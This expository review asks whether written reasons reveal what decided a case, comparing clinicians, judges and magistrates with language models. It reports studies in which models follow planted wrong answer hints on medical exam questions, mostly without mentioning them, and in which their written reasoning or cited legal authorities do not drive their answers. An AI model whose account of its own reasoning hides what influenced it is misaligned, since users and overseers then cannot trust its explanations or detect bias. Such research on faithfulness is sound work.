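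Kourtidis and colleagues didn't ask the doctors what had swayed them, so the experiment shows how their reasoning may have shifted but not whether they would have admitted it. It resembles the one with death penalty studies, in which students' prior views changed how good the evidence looked to them. A doctor who sincerely finds a normal test result reassuring will cite it, and will probably not mention that she was already confident when she read it.

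### Wrong hints in medical exam questions

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial models on 100 questions from MedQA, which are written in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They added a hint to each question, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." The models did very well without hints, but when a hint was wrong, they usually followed it.

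| Model | Correct without a hint | Chose the hinted answer when it was wrong | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | 65 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86% | 80% | 69 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | 74 points |

ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in 51% of its explanations when the hint was wrong. The 51% includes explanations of answers in which Claude rejected the hint, so it isn't the acknowledgement rate as defined earlier. Claude rejected the hint on 20 questions and gave answers that agreed with it on 80. If Claude mentioned the hint every time it rejected it, then it mentioned it in only 31 of the 80 answers that agreed with the hint, or 39%. If it never mentioned a hint that it rejected, the figure would be 51 of the 80, or 64%.

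Claude was more open about the hint than the other two models, but it followed wrong hints about as often as they did. Its explanations would at least have given a doctor a chance to notice the problem, unlike the other models' explanations.

Afolabi and colleagues' keyword search may have missed subtle mentions, but that could hardly explain why the count for two models was near zero. The wording of the hint is a bigger concern, because a model may treat a flat statement that B is correct as an instruction, or as information from someone who has the answer key, and then try to explain why B might be right. Its answer would then be a poor guide to how it would treat a doubtful remark in a patient's file.

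The same study also tested a subtler influence by showing the models three solved examples before each question, all with B as the correct answer. This had almost no effect. When B was wrong, the models chose it only 1 to 2% of the time. No explanation mentioned the pattern, but omitting it was appropriate because it had little or no influence on the answers. Older models had followed a similar pattern in tests by Turpin and colleagues, so newer models may be more robust to it, or medical questions may be less susceptible to it.

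### Facts that models cite and facts that change their answers

Most explanations of a diagnosis cite facts about the patient. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for comparing the concepts an explanation cites with those that affect the answer. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026), a second language model writes realistic versions of the question, each with one concept changed, and a statistical model combines the results to estimate how much each concept matters. Rewriting the question keeps the case plausible, whereas deleting a fact can leave an odd gap in the patient's history. However, the method relies on the second model to change only the intended concept.

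Bolla and colleagues used a cruder method. They asked six models to answer 150 MedQA questions and name the concepts behind each answer, then deleted those concepts from the question one at a time. The answer changed only 23% of the time, which they take to mean that models cite many facts that don't drive their decisions.

One problem with this conclusion is that exam questions often contain several clues to the same answer. One question used by Afolabi and colleagues describes a baby with repeated infections, pale skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. Someone who used all four clues would probably reach the same diagnosis if the silver hair were missing. As with the patient who was over 60 and had typical angina, removing one fact at a time can make an accurate explanation look unsound.

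Answers also change for no good reason. Bolla and colleagues separately reworded each question without changing the medical facts, which gives a rough estimate of how often this happens.

| Model | Answers that changed after removing a cited concept | Answers that changed after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 14% |
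| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |
| MedGemma 27B | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 28% | 51% |

Removing a cited concept changed DeepSeek-R1's and MedGemma's answers more than twice as often as rewording did, so at least some of the concepts they cited seem to have mattered. For GLM, MiniMax and OpenBioLLM, the test can't distinguish the effect of losing a concept from general instability in their answers. The comparison is strict because rewording changed the whole question, while deletion removed only part of it.

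Instability may also explain what Bolla and colleagues call the correctness paradox. Removing a cited concept changed the answer 21% of the time when the model was right and 40% of the time when it was wrong. They suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then invent reasons. But an unsure model is more likely both to be wrong and to change its answer after any edit. Each model was indeed more likely to change its answer after a concept was removed on questions where its answers already varied from run to run. The result is therefore weak evidence that correct answers have less faithful explanations.

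Afolabi and colleagues ran a similar test. Their models gave up to five reasoning steps, each with a quotation from the question, and the researchers blacked out the relevant part of the question one step at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer, so a single cited fact was rarely necessary. The test doesn't show whether the models used the reasoning they wrote, because the researchers did not change that reasoning.

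They also found that removing facts was more likely to correct a wrong answer than to make a right answer wrong, and they treat this as likely evidence of unfaithfulness. The difference was statistically clear only for ChatGPT, which had answered just eight questions wrong. Overall, removing facts slightly reduced all three models' accuracy.

A model that can identify what its answer depends on should also be able to identify what would change it. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six models to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would make another answer correct. For example, MedGemma, calculating a heparin dose for a 50-kilogram patient, correctly identified that doubling the weight would double the dose. In one failure, GPT-4o-mini changed the sex of a patient with an inflamed bowel from male to female, but its answer stayed the same.

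Only 25% of the attempts succeeded, although MedGemma's success rate was 63%. Part of the difficulty came from the task. The researchers used the first alternative on the list as the target, and some alternatives may have been impossible to reach with a small change. Language models judged whether the changes were plausible, without any check by a clinician.

### When the reasoning ignores a changed fact

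Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, looked at answers and written reasoning together. They edited medical questions by changing the patient's age or sex, reversing a finding such as "reports fever", or swapping words such as "mild" and "severe". They then checked whether the reasoning of 11 open models mentioned the new detail and whether the answer changed. Their figures imply the following breakdown:

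| | Reasoning mentions the new detail | Reasoning doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 2.9% | 16.6% |
| Answer stayed the same | 7.6% | 72.9% |

Xu and colleagues emphasise the 72.9% of cases in which neither the reasoning nor the answer responded to the edit. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B clearly misread the edited question, reasoning about acute mountain sickness when the question now asked about the chronic kind. But two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. Keeping the answer was therefore usually reasonable, and an explanation isn't unfaithful if it leaves out a detail that made no difference.

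The top row is more relevant to hidden influences. When an edit changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned the new detail only about 15% of the time, against 9% when the answer stayed the same. The correlation between influence and mention, the measure Cheah and colleagues use, is about 0.07. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because the researchers counted mentions by matching words, and only about half of the mentions they counted were genuine. Some answers probably also changed because of the wording rather than the medical detail.

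Other tests in the study suggest that these models didn't need their written reasoning. Deleting, reordering or altering steps left accuracy almost unchanged, and most models did about as well when they answered without writing any steps. Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning it doesn't drive the answer. They call it unfaithful only if it also misdescribes what did drive the answer, so a decorative explanation could still be accurate.

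These results come mostly from small models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers also tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but they didn't save the reasoning those models gave for the edited questions, so they could compare only the answers.

### Changing the patient's age, sex or race

Purkayastha and colleagues added a sentence such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" to the start of each of their 150 questions, using six combinations of race and sex. The models changed their answers in 20% of 5,400 comparisons. These changes may not reflect demographic bias, because the researchers did not test a neutral sentence of similar length for comparison. When Bolla and colleagues reworded questions without adding demographic information, the same six models changed their answers about 23% of the time.

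Some of the added sentences also did not fit the questions. One came before a question about the statistics of a cancer study, and others could have put a 45-year-old at the start of a case about a newborn. A model may well change its answer when a question contradicts itself. The paraphrase tests by Yang and colleagues showed that the raw rate of changed answers is weak evidence of bias.

Changes that consistently go in one direction, such as less urgent treatment for women, would be better evidence. Xu and colleagues come slightly closer by considering the consequences. Two clinicians reviewed 75 answers to edited questions and agreed that 10 of the changes were harmful. In one, changing the patient's demographic details led a model to treat signs resembling sepsis, a dangerous response to infection, as non-urgent. Such a change matters to the patient whether it comes from prejudice or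 instability, but only prejudice would repeatedly affect the same kind of patient.

The reasoning can also change while the diagnosis stays the same. In *MEDEQUALQA*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) changed only the pronouns in about 2,000 medical questions and measured how similar GPT-4.1's explanations were in meaning. The average similarity was about 0.85, where 1 means identical. In some of the least similar pairs, GPT-4.1 treated a different symptom as decisive when the pronoun changed. If the pronoun caused this, it would resemble the way people choose different criteria for male and female job candidates. But the differences could be ordinary variation between runs, because the researchers don't report how similar the explanations are when the same question is repeated.

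None of these studies measured how often models' explanations mention it when a patient's age, sex or race influenced the answer. The figures from Xu and colleagues combine demographic edits with changes to symptoms and severity. Purkayastha and colleagues used a language model to search the explanations for stereotypes. It raised 3,128 flags, but 1,932 of them were labeled "Other", and no clinician checked them. A patient's demographics could also influence an answer whose explanation contains no stereotypes, and an explanation that mentions a patient's sex could be medically sound.

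### From test cases to the clinic

Written cases can be a good substitute for real patients in studies of how doctors judge. In *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. I*, rheumatologists' assessments of written cases correlated at 0.90 with their assessments of the same patients in person. The setting can still affect how much weight clinicians give to each piece of information. When nurses in *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* moved from written cases to a computerised dummy patient, the experienced nurses paid more attention to breathing rate. Neither study shows that clinicians' explanations of their decisions are equally accurate for real patients and written cases.

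Exam questions are a poorer substitute. They present the important facts in a few sentences and have one correct answer, whereas a doctor in a clinic has to decide what to ask and may never learn whether the diagnosis was right. Models may also have been trained on published exam questions. If a model has memorized an answer, its explanation can't describe much reasoning, but the same model might reason more about an unfamiliar patient.

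A referral letter that names a diagnosis is probably the closest clinical equivalent to a hint such as "the correct answer is option B". Clinicians have good reason to take such a letter seriously, because the colleague who wrote it has examined the patient, but giving it too much weight would be a bias. A useful test would vary how trustworthy the letter is and check whether the model's explanation shows how much the model relied on it.

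The samples are also small, at 100 questions. Given the margins of error, the rate of following a wrong hint is between 65 and 82% for ChatGPT and between 77 and 91% for Gemini, so the study can't establish which does so more often. The large gap between Claude and the other two in how often they mention the hint is more reliable, at least for these versions and this kind of hint.

Patients are unlikely to make up for these weaknesses by spotting bad explanations. Afolabi and colleagues also had five physicians and ten laypeople rate the three models' answers to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well. Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. These ratings cover the quality and plausibility of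 the answers, and even the physicians had no way of telling how the models had produced them.

Clinical notes raise a different problem, because doctors don't write them mainly to report their reasoning. A note tells colleagues what the doctor found and plans to do, and it may have to justify the treatment later, so a good note can leave out an early hunch. Kourtidis and colleagues describe an analysis of notes from consultations with actors who played patients. Doctors who had no list of suggestions mostly recorded observations related to their final diagnosis, while those who had seen a list also recorded observations relevant to other possible diagnoses.

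The researchers take this to mean that the unaided doctors had focused almost entirely on one diagnosis. If so, their one-sided notes were faithful to their reasoning. But the doctors might have considered other illnesses and written down only what supported their conclusion. We can't tell which happened from the notes alone. Since the researchers filmed the consultations, they could compare each note with the questions the doctor asked.

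## Do written legal reasons show what decided the case?

An experiment by Spamann and Klöhn (2016), *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, suggests that a judge's written explanation is no more faithful than a doctor's note, even though courts publish their reasons so that the parties and other courts can check them.

The researchers gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes each to decide a slightly modified version of a real appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. The briefs were fictitious and focused on one easily understood legal issue. The researchers made four versions of the case by varying a weak precedent (an earlier decision that bore on the issue without settling it) and legally irrelevant facts that made the defendant more or less sympathetic.

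Judges upheld the lower court's decision 45 percentage points more often for one defendant than for the other, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted in a survey that the precedent would matter more. The judges' written reasons fitted this prediction much better than their decisions did. In those reasons, the judges discussed the precedent, other legal considerations and policy, and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

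### How much can 32 judges show?

Leaving aside sampling error, a 45-point gap means at least 45% of the judges, or about 14 of the 32, would have decided the other way if they had read about the other defendant, though nobody can tell which ones.

If each defendant had 16 judges, the margin of error on the gap is roughly plus or minus 30 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap (p < 0.01), but the true effect could be anywhere from 15 to 75 points. The study could also easily have missed a 20-point effect from the precedent.

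This makes it hard to fault the judges for writing about the precedent, which may have swayed some of them. Even if it swayed nobody, a judge could accurately explain why a weak precedent doesn't settle the case. Leaving out the defendant is harder to defend as faithful. None of the 14 swayed judges mentioned the defendant, though with so few judges, the true acknowledgement rate could still be as high as about 20%.

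Later experiments make the sympathy effect look less general. In *Law Matters*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case, and varied which party was more sympathetic. They found no evidence that sympathy mattered, and at best weak evidence that the law did. They preregistered their design and had nearly twice as many judges as the earlier study. If sympathy didn't influence those decisions, omitting it from the reasons didn't make them unfaithful.

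The kind of person deciding also seems to matter. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 of the judges with 91 students from elite US law schools who decided the same war crimes appeal. The students' decisions followed the law rather than their sympathies, while the judges had done the opposite. If a student and a judge both wrote that the precedent supported the lower court, the explanation might be faithful from the student and unfaithful from the judge, and a reader couldn't tell the difference from the wording.

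### Turning a preference into a legal finding

A judge who favours one party must still give a reason that the law recognises. In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019), serving Chinese judges decided cases in which the researchers varied legally irrelevant facts. These facts influenced the judges, as they had in earlier studies. Liu and Li then examined how the judges justified their decisions.

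They found that judges used several legal techniques, which are easiest to follow in an invented case. A landlord hands over a flat three weeks late, and the tenant's furniture gets damp in temporary storage. The tenant sues for the damage. A judge who has read that the landlord is a dishonest person could rule against him in any of these ways:

- interpret a legal standard strictly, so that three weeks is not a "reasonable" delay
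- stretch a legal concept, so that late delivery of the keys counts as a failure to deliver the flat
- decide that a law protecting consumers applies to the lease
- find that the delay caused the damage, and that the landlord should have foreseen it
- infer from the landlord's messages that he never intended to keep to the date

If the landlord seemed decent, the same judge could find that the storage company alone was to blame for damp in a storage unit. Judges routinely make findings like these in good faith, so an appeal court that read only one of the two judgments would have little reason to suspect bias.

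The pattern resembles the shifting criteria that Norton and colleagues found in hiring, but legal decisions offer many more opportunities for it. Searching judgments for improper reasons is therefore a poor way to find bias. Comparing how judges rule on foreseeability for likeable and unlikeable parties would be much more informative.

Liu and Li studied what judges decided and wrote, so their results don't show whether the judges knowingly hid their bias. They observe that judges rarely reveal influences they know they should ignore, but a judge who dislikes the landlord may sincerely find the damage more foreseeable. In an earlier experiment, *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018), Chinese judges who had to write down their reasons before deciding were less biased, which would be surprising if all of them had been knowingly favouring one side.

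### Precedent that judges use but do not cite

Chinese judges also leave out the influence of precedent, which most legal systems consider legitimate. The Supreme People's Court forbids courts to cite earlier decisions, including its own, as the basis for a judgment. The only exception is the "Guiding Cases", which it selects and edits and which numbered just 92 by the end of 2017. In surveys, most Chinese judges have said that precedent plays at most a marginal role in their decisions.

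Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, tested this with 48 judges and a version of the war crimes appeal. Each judge had up to an hour and received, at random, a precedent that weakly opposed, weakly supported or strongly supported the defendant's position. Among judges who received the strongly supportive precedent, 60% overturned the conviction, compared with 14% and 18% in the other two groups.

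The computer also recorded what the judges read. They spent 13% of their time on the precedent and 4% on the statutes, and 68% opened the precedent first. Their verdicts also depended on which precedent they had received. Reading time alone would be weak evidence of influence, since the British GPs in Harries's studies looked up plenty of information that didn't affect their prescriptions. Only 29% of the judges mentioned the precedent in their reasons.

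In the American experiment, judges discussed a precedent that had no detectable effect on their decisions, while the Chinese judges seldom mentioned one that apparently had a large effect. In both countries, the written reasons followed the local convention about what a judgment should contain and were a poor guide to what had influenced the judges.

The citation ban is enough to explain why the Chinese judges didn't mention precedent in their judgments, but it doesn't so easily explain their survey answers, since they could have admitted using precedent there. They may have been repeating the official position, or they may not have noticed how much they relied on earlier cases. Their answers may also have been accurate for their ordinary work. Few of them can have known much international criminal law, and a judge facing an unfamiliar statute has more use for an example of how another court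 applied it.

Liu and colleagues had only about 16 judges for each precedent, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. A larger follow-up, *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann and colleagues, 2021), ran a similar experiment with 299 judges from seven countries, including China and the United States, and found no precedent effects. The surveyed judges may have been closer to the truth than the smaller experiment implied.

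### What English magistrates say they weigh

The experiments with judges compared groups, but Dhami (2001), in *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, modelled the decisions of individual English magistrates. Most magistrates are members of the public without legal qualifications. When a court adjourns a criminal case, they decide whether to release the defendant until the next hearing, with or without conditions such as living at a particular address, or to keep the defendant in custody. The Bail Act 1976 governs how they should decide.

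Dhami fitted three models to magistrates' bail decisions. Franklin's rule is a weighted sum of the cues, like the regressions that judgement analysts use. Dawes' rule adds up the cues without weighting them. In both, several cues in the defendant's favour can outweigh one against. The third model, the Matching Heuristic, checks a few cues in order and predicts conditions or custody as soon as one cue supports that decision. If none does, it predicts unconditional bail.

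The Matching Heuristic described and predicted the decisions better than the other two models. According to this model, magistrates looked at little of the available information and based each decision on a single cue. Some magistrates relied on a cue that the law on bail mentions. Others relied on extra-legal cues, which concerned the defendant or the control of crime, but magistrates did not report these as influential.

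In two of the studies, magistrates decided hypothetical cases and ranked the cues by importance. In the third, observers recorded decisions in two real courts, and magistrates filled in a questionnaire afterwards. The rankings and questionnaire answers describe how magistrates decide cases in general, not why they made a particular decision.

Magistrates usually sit in small groups, so the fitted model in the courtroom study describes what a group decided, while the questionnaires record what individuals thought. A group can follow a rule that none of its members would recognise. For example, if two members tend to defer to a third, the decisions will reflect the cue the third member favours. The hypothetical cases avoid this problem because each magistrate decided alone.

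A rule can predict decisions well without describing how people made them. Suppose the rule uses a single cue, whether the prosecution opposes bail. Prosecutors are more likely to oppose bail when the offence is serious and the defendant has missed hearings before. A magistrate who carefully considered both might then seem to be simply following the prosecutor. Dhami reports few correlations between the cues presented in court, which makes this less likely, but magistrates may have noticed things that weren't on the observers' list.

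The magistrates erred in a more worrying direction than the GPs, who were usually right when they said a cue hadn't influenced them. But nearly all the cues in the GPs' cases were medically legitimate. When Dhami's cases included cues that the law on bail does not mention, those were the ones magistrates left out.

Magistrates were also very confident in their decisions, although they disagreed with one another and were sometimes inconsistent in their own decisions. Bail information schemes, which give courts extra information about defendants, made magistrates more confident without changing their decisions. A magistrate with more information has more to cite, so the schemes could make explanations more detailed without making them more faithful.

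### What moves a language model's verdict

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the war crimes appeal to GPT-4o, again varying the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. The model followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, as the law students had done. The researchers tried several prompts to make it behave more like the federal judges, including telling it outright to consider sympathy, but none worked.

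*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025) reports that when GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts, it always dismissed them as legally irrelevant. This finding comes from a summary that another model, Claude, drafted and the researchers lightly edited. The dismissals are consistent with GPT-4o's verdicts, which didn't depend on those facts. They are modest evidence of faithfulness, because calling a fact legally irrelevant is a claim about the law, and a judge swayed by sympathy could have made the same claim.

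Posner and Saran then gave GPT-5 the car accident case that 61 federal judges had decided. The accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska, and the question was which state's law applied. A court in Wyoming had a fixed rule that pointed to the state where the accident happened, while a court in South Dakota had a looser standard that pointed to the state where both parties lived. An article in French, *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, describes the study in detail.

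GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time, whichever party was more sympathetic. The judges did so 52% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, according to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, OpenAI's o4-mini 79% and GPT-4.1 50%. Someone who always applied the law of the state where the accident happened would also score 50%, because that choice is right in Wyoming and wrong in South Dakota.

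Carelessness is only one possible explanation for the judges' low score. Posner and Saran point out that a standard leaves judges some discretion, and that they may depart from the expected answer to avoid an unjust one. A judge who did this could write a faithful opinion only by admitting that the expected answer seemed unjust, and might be reluctant to do so.

These experiments show which facts changed a model's verdict. They don't compare those facts with the model's written reasons, which a test of faithfulness would also need to do. For GPT-5, the explanation "I applied the rule of the state where the court sits" would at least predict all its verdicts. But sympathy didn't detectably bias either model, so there was no known bias of that kind for their written reasons to mention or omit.

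Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors with different political views and collected 432,000 decisions with rationales. The juror's ideology strongly affected how severe the verdict was. Emotional statements by the defendant could backfire, and Wu suggests that jurors may have taken them as signs of guilt or inconsistency. The rationales alone can't confirm this, because we don't know whether they match what drove the verdicts. It would be useful to count how many rationales mention the juror's politics in cases where changing the politics changes the verdict.

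### Direct tests of models' legal reasons

Very few studies have checked a model's stated legal reasons against what changes its verdict. The most direct is *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026), which tested whether verdicts depend on the legal authority a model names, such as a treaty article or a contract clause. It used seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

In one of the paper's examples, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters without consent. The researchers ask whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. They then ask about the same facts under Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A model whose verdict depends on the article should find a violation of Article 8 but probably not of Article 3.

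For a baseline, the researchers also reworded the question without changing the article. These are the results for five models, each with 30 human rights cases:

| Model | Reasoning names the article | Verdict changes when the article changes | Verdict changes when the question is reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 31% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 59% | 23% |
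| Llama 3 8B | 80% | 41% | 15% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 37% | 17% |

Sadhu and colleagues conclude that when a model names an authority, this is poor evidence that its verdict depends on it. They are surely right, but mainly because the prompt asked about a particular article and told the models to name the law they relied on, so most of them named it by repeating the question in their opening sentence. A lawyer chooses what to cite from many possible authorities, so the citation is more informative.

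The verdicts also depended on the article more than the table makes it seem. Only 15 of the 30 cases involved a violation of the original article. If none involved a violation of the substitute, a perfect judge would change the verdict in those 15 cases, or 50%. The models changed 31 to 59% of verdicts, which is not far from 50% and well above the rate for rewording.

A fairer test uses only cases where the correct answers to the two questions differ. A model that made no errors would change its verdict in every such case, while a model that ignored the clause it named would give the same verdict both times. Sadhu and colleagues had 12 such cases involving confidentiality agreements, and six models changed their verdicts in 50 to 67% of them. Those models answered 58 to 77% of the confidentiality questions correctly overall. If a model is right 70% of the time and its errors are random, its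 two verdicts will differ in 58% of these cases (0.7² + 0.3²). Ordinary mistakes could therefore fully explain why the models didn't change their verdicts every time.

In another task, the models had to choose which of five statements correctly described what an earlier US case had decided. The researchers replaced the case's name with "Doe v. Roe" and left the surrounding text alone. No model changed more than 22% of its answers, and at least one changed none. The researchers acknowledge that the name may have been redundant. A lawyer who can tell from the text what a case decided doesn't need its name, but it would still be proper to cite the case by name.

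The study also read each model's developing verdict from its internal activity at the end of every sentence. No model settled on a verdict before naming the article. This is weak evidence that the article guided the decision, because the models named it in their first sentence, leaving hardly any earlier point at which a verdict could have been detected.

Sadhu and colleagues describe one other legal study of this kind, *FACET* by Jambula (2026), which changed facts in US cases about civil wrongs such as negligence. Models adjusted which factors they credited when the factors were moderately standard, but not when they were the most canonical. We would expect this from a decision-maker that infers its reasons from a textbook, because it would cite the most canonical factors whatever the facts of the case.

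*JPO* (2026) trained a model to predict criminal sentences, using reasoning written by a second model that had already seen the correct judgment. At first, the second model argued backwards from the judgment, and the developers had to instruct it to reason forwards from the facts. Legal experts changed one decisive fact, such as the amount of drugs or the severity of an injury, in each of 500 test cases. Training on the forward reasoning made the first model respond correctly to these changes much more often.

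The developers take this as evidence that the written reasoning drives the prediction. The result does show that the model responds to legally relevant facts, but the amount of drugs could affect the predicted sentence directly and the reasoning separately. Changing the reasoning while keeping the facts the same would test the claim better.

Other studies are related but don't test whether stated reasons are faithful. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) examines whether reducing bias in programs that classify legal documents also changes how faithful their explanations are. Its explanations are scores that a separate method gives to individual words, so they aren't the program's own account. Work that translates laws and contracts into formal logic checks whether an answer follows from the stated reasoning, not whether that reasoning produced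 the answer.

The experiment with American judges varied a fact that the law excludes and checked whether the judges' reasons mentioned it. The three direct tests instead concern proper legal considerations. They can show that a model cites a law or fact that made no difference to its decision, but they provide little evidence about whether its reasons would disclose the influence of a defendant's charm.

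### A judgment as a justification

Many lawyers would say that judgments should not be held to this standard, because a judgment is a public justification, not a report of the judge's thinking. The parties and an appeal court could not use a statement like "I found the defendant likeable", and a judge who leaves it out has not given a false report.

The argument is strong when readers share that understanding. A Chinese lawyer who knows that courts may not cite ordinary precedents won't conclude that a judge ignored them because the judgment doesn't mention them. A public justification is also useful regardless of what led the judge to the decision. It commits the court to a legal position that others can attack, and it rules out results that nobody could defend.

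But a judgment can also be inaccurate as a justification. In the American war crimes experiment, judges with the same precedent and the same relevant facts reached opposite results. If the law allowed only one of those results, some of the opinions were legally wrong. If it allowed both, many judges apparently chose between them based on the defendant's character. In that case, an opinion that presented its result as the only one open to the court would misstate the law, even if no reader took it as an account of how the judge actually decided.

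The argument also doesn't apply to direct questions about influence. Dhami asked magistrates which cues mattered in their decisions, and surveys asked Chinese judges how much they relied on precedent. Both groups were reporting what influenced them and didn't have to justify a result. If these answers are also inaccurate, the form of a judgment can't be the only reason that influences go unmentioned.

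Written reasons that show the law permitted a sentence don't help a defendant who suspects prejudice, because they don't show that someone from another background would have received the same sentence. The judges in Liu and Li's study could support a biased result with findings that each looked acceptable on their own, and Liu and Li conclude that written reasons are a doubtful guarantee of judicial transparency. An appeal court that can catch a bad legal argument will still miss a bias that only leads a judge to choose one good argument over another.

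Language models learn from published judgments, so they learn to write justifications. Posner calls this material the "official story" of law, and in an April 2026 lecture he said of AI systems that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions", according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Someone who asks a model why it reached a verdict may get an imitation of a judicial opinion instead of a report of what decided the case, with nothing to indicate the difference.

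In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had law students grade GPT-5.4's written assessments of freedom of expression cases. They ignored the model's hidden reasoning, which they liken to a court's undisclosed deliberations. The hidden reasoning ran to about 1,700 to 3,500 tokens, compared with 1,000 to 1,300 for the visible text. Ignoring it is reasonable when grading a justification, but someone looking for bias would want to see it.

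Their results also suggest that legal reasons can improve without the decisions improving. When the prompt included an expert's step-by-step guide, the students' average rating for how thoroughly the model covered each step rose from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5. But the model's accuracy in predicting the court's rulings fell from 82% to 77%, the same score it would have got by always answering "violation". The drop is only one case out of 22, so it means little.

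Some written reasons may soon reflect the judge's thinking even less. Liu and Li (2024) describe a process in which a judge decides the case, an AI writes reasoning to support the decision, and the judge revises the text. They expect this pattern to last however good AI becomes, because judges remain accountable for the outcome. They worry that it will strengthen judges' existing beliefs, though their experiment with real judges gave mixed evidence. Unless the judge has told the AI what led to the decision, even an excellent justification can match the judge's actual reasons only by inference or by luck.

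## Do formal procedures make people's stated reasons more accurate?

The American federal judges who decided the war crimes appeal had to enter a verdict before writing their reasons, so they couldn't revise the verdict as they wrote (Liu, 2016, *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*). Many courts, hospitals and companies instead try to control the order and content of people's reasoning with formalised decision procedures. These are steps, criteria or rules, fixed in advance, that people must follow to reach a decision.

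Suppose a clinic has a score sheet for knee injuries. A clinician scores four findings (pain, swelling, tenderness and stiffness) from 0 to 2 each, and treats the patient if the total is 5 or more. One patient deserves a 1 for each finding, so his total should be 4. But he is a doctor, and the clinician takes his complaints more seriously than other patients'. She gives him a 2 for pain, which brings the total to 5, and she treats him.

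Her explanation, "he scored 5", is true. The total did produce the decision, since she would have sent him home if he had scored 4. But his profession biased one of the scores in that total, and the sheet has no box for recording that.

A procedure like this can have three different effects:

- It can reduce the bias. If the sheet defined a 2 for pain as "wakes the patient at night", sympathy would have less room to raise the score.
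- It can bind the decision, which means that the recorded steps are the ones that produce it. The clinician's sheet did this, although it didn't remove her bias.
- It can merely tidy the record. A clinician who decides to treat the patient and then picks four scores that add up to 5 will leave exactly the same sheet.

Formal procedures make people's stated reasons more faithful when they bind the decision to those reasons. They can also help by reducing bias, because an explanation that never mentions favouritism becomes more accurate once favouritism no longer affects the decision. A procedure that only tidies the record makes explanations more plausible but not more faithful.

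Even when a bias gets into a score, the sheet limits its effect on the decision. Raising the pain score by one point wherever possible would change the decision in 13 of the 81 possible combinations of the four scores, or 16% of cases if all combinations were equally likely. An auditor can also use the sheet to look for bias in individual scores. For example, the clinic could check whether patients who are doctors get higher pain scores than other patients with the same swelling and stiffness. It couldn't do this if the clinician had written only "needs treatment".

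### Writing reasons before the verdict

Most research on these procedures measures whether they reduce bias or bring decisions closer to a rule. In one of Liu's experiments, 81 Chinese judges decided a case in which a poor man taking his pregnant wife to hospital by motorcycle hit another man, who then spent 56 days in hospital. The law required full compensation, which was more than the motorcyclist could easily afford. All the judges gave reasons, but 37 wrote them before deciding and 44 afterwards. Among those who wrote first, 65% ordered full compensation, compared with 32% of the others. The true difference could be anywhere from about 12 to 54 percentage points.

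This experiment measured how closely the judges followed the law, not whether their reasons were faithful, but only reasons written before a verdict could have caused it. The judges who wrote first were less confident in their decisions (56% on average, against 69% for those who decided first). Liu suggests that the judges who decided first used the writing to convince themselves of the verdict they had already given.

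In another experiment, Liu tested bias directly with 145 judges. They read a case in which robbers snatched a woman's handbag from her car, and she chased their motorcycle and knocked it down, killing one of them. The judges had to decide whether she had gone beyond lawful self-defence. Half of them also read that the money in the handbag was a bribe she had taken as a government official, a matter for a separate trial. Some judges decided at once, some wrote down reasons first, and some had to wait a minute before giving a verdict.

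| Procedure | Average sentence, bribe mentioned (years) | Average sentence, no bribe (years) | Gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 2.04 | 0.74 | 1.30 |
| Write reasons first | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Wait for a minute | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

Writing and waiting each seem to have removed about three quarters of the bias. But each group had fewer than 30 judges, and the reduction was only marginally significant for writing and just short of that for waiting. Waiting also left the gap in conviction rates between the two versions almost unchanged, at 14 percentage points instead of 15.

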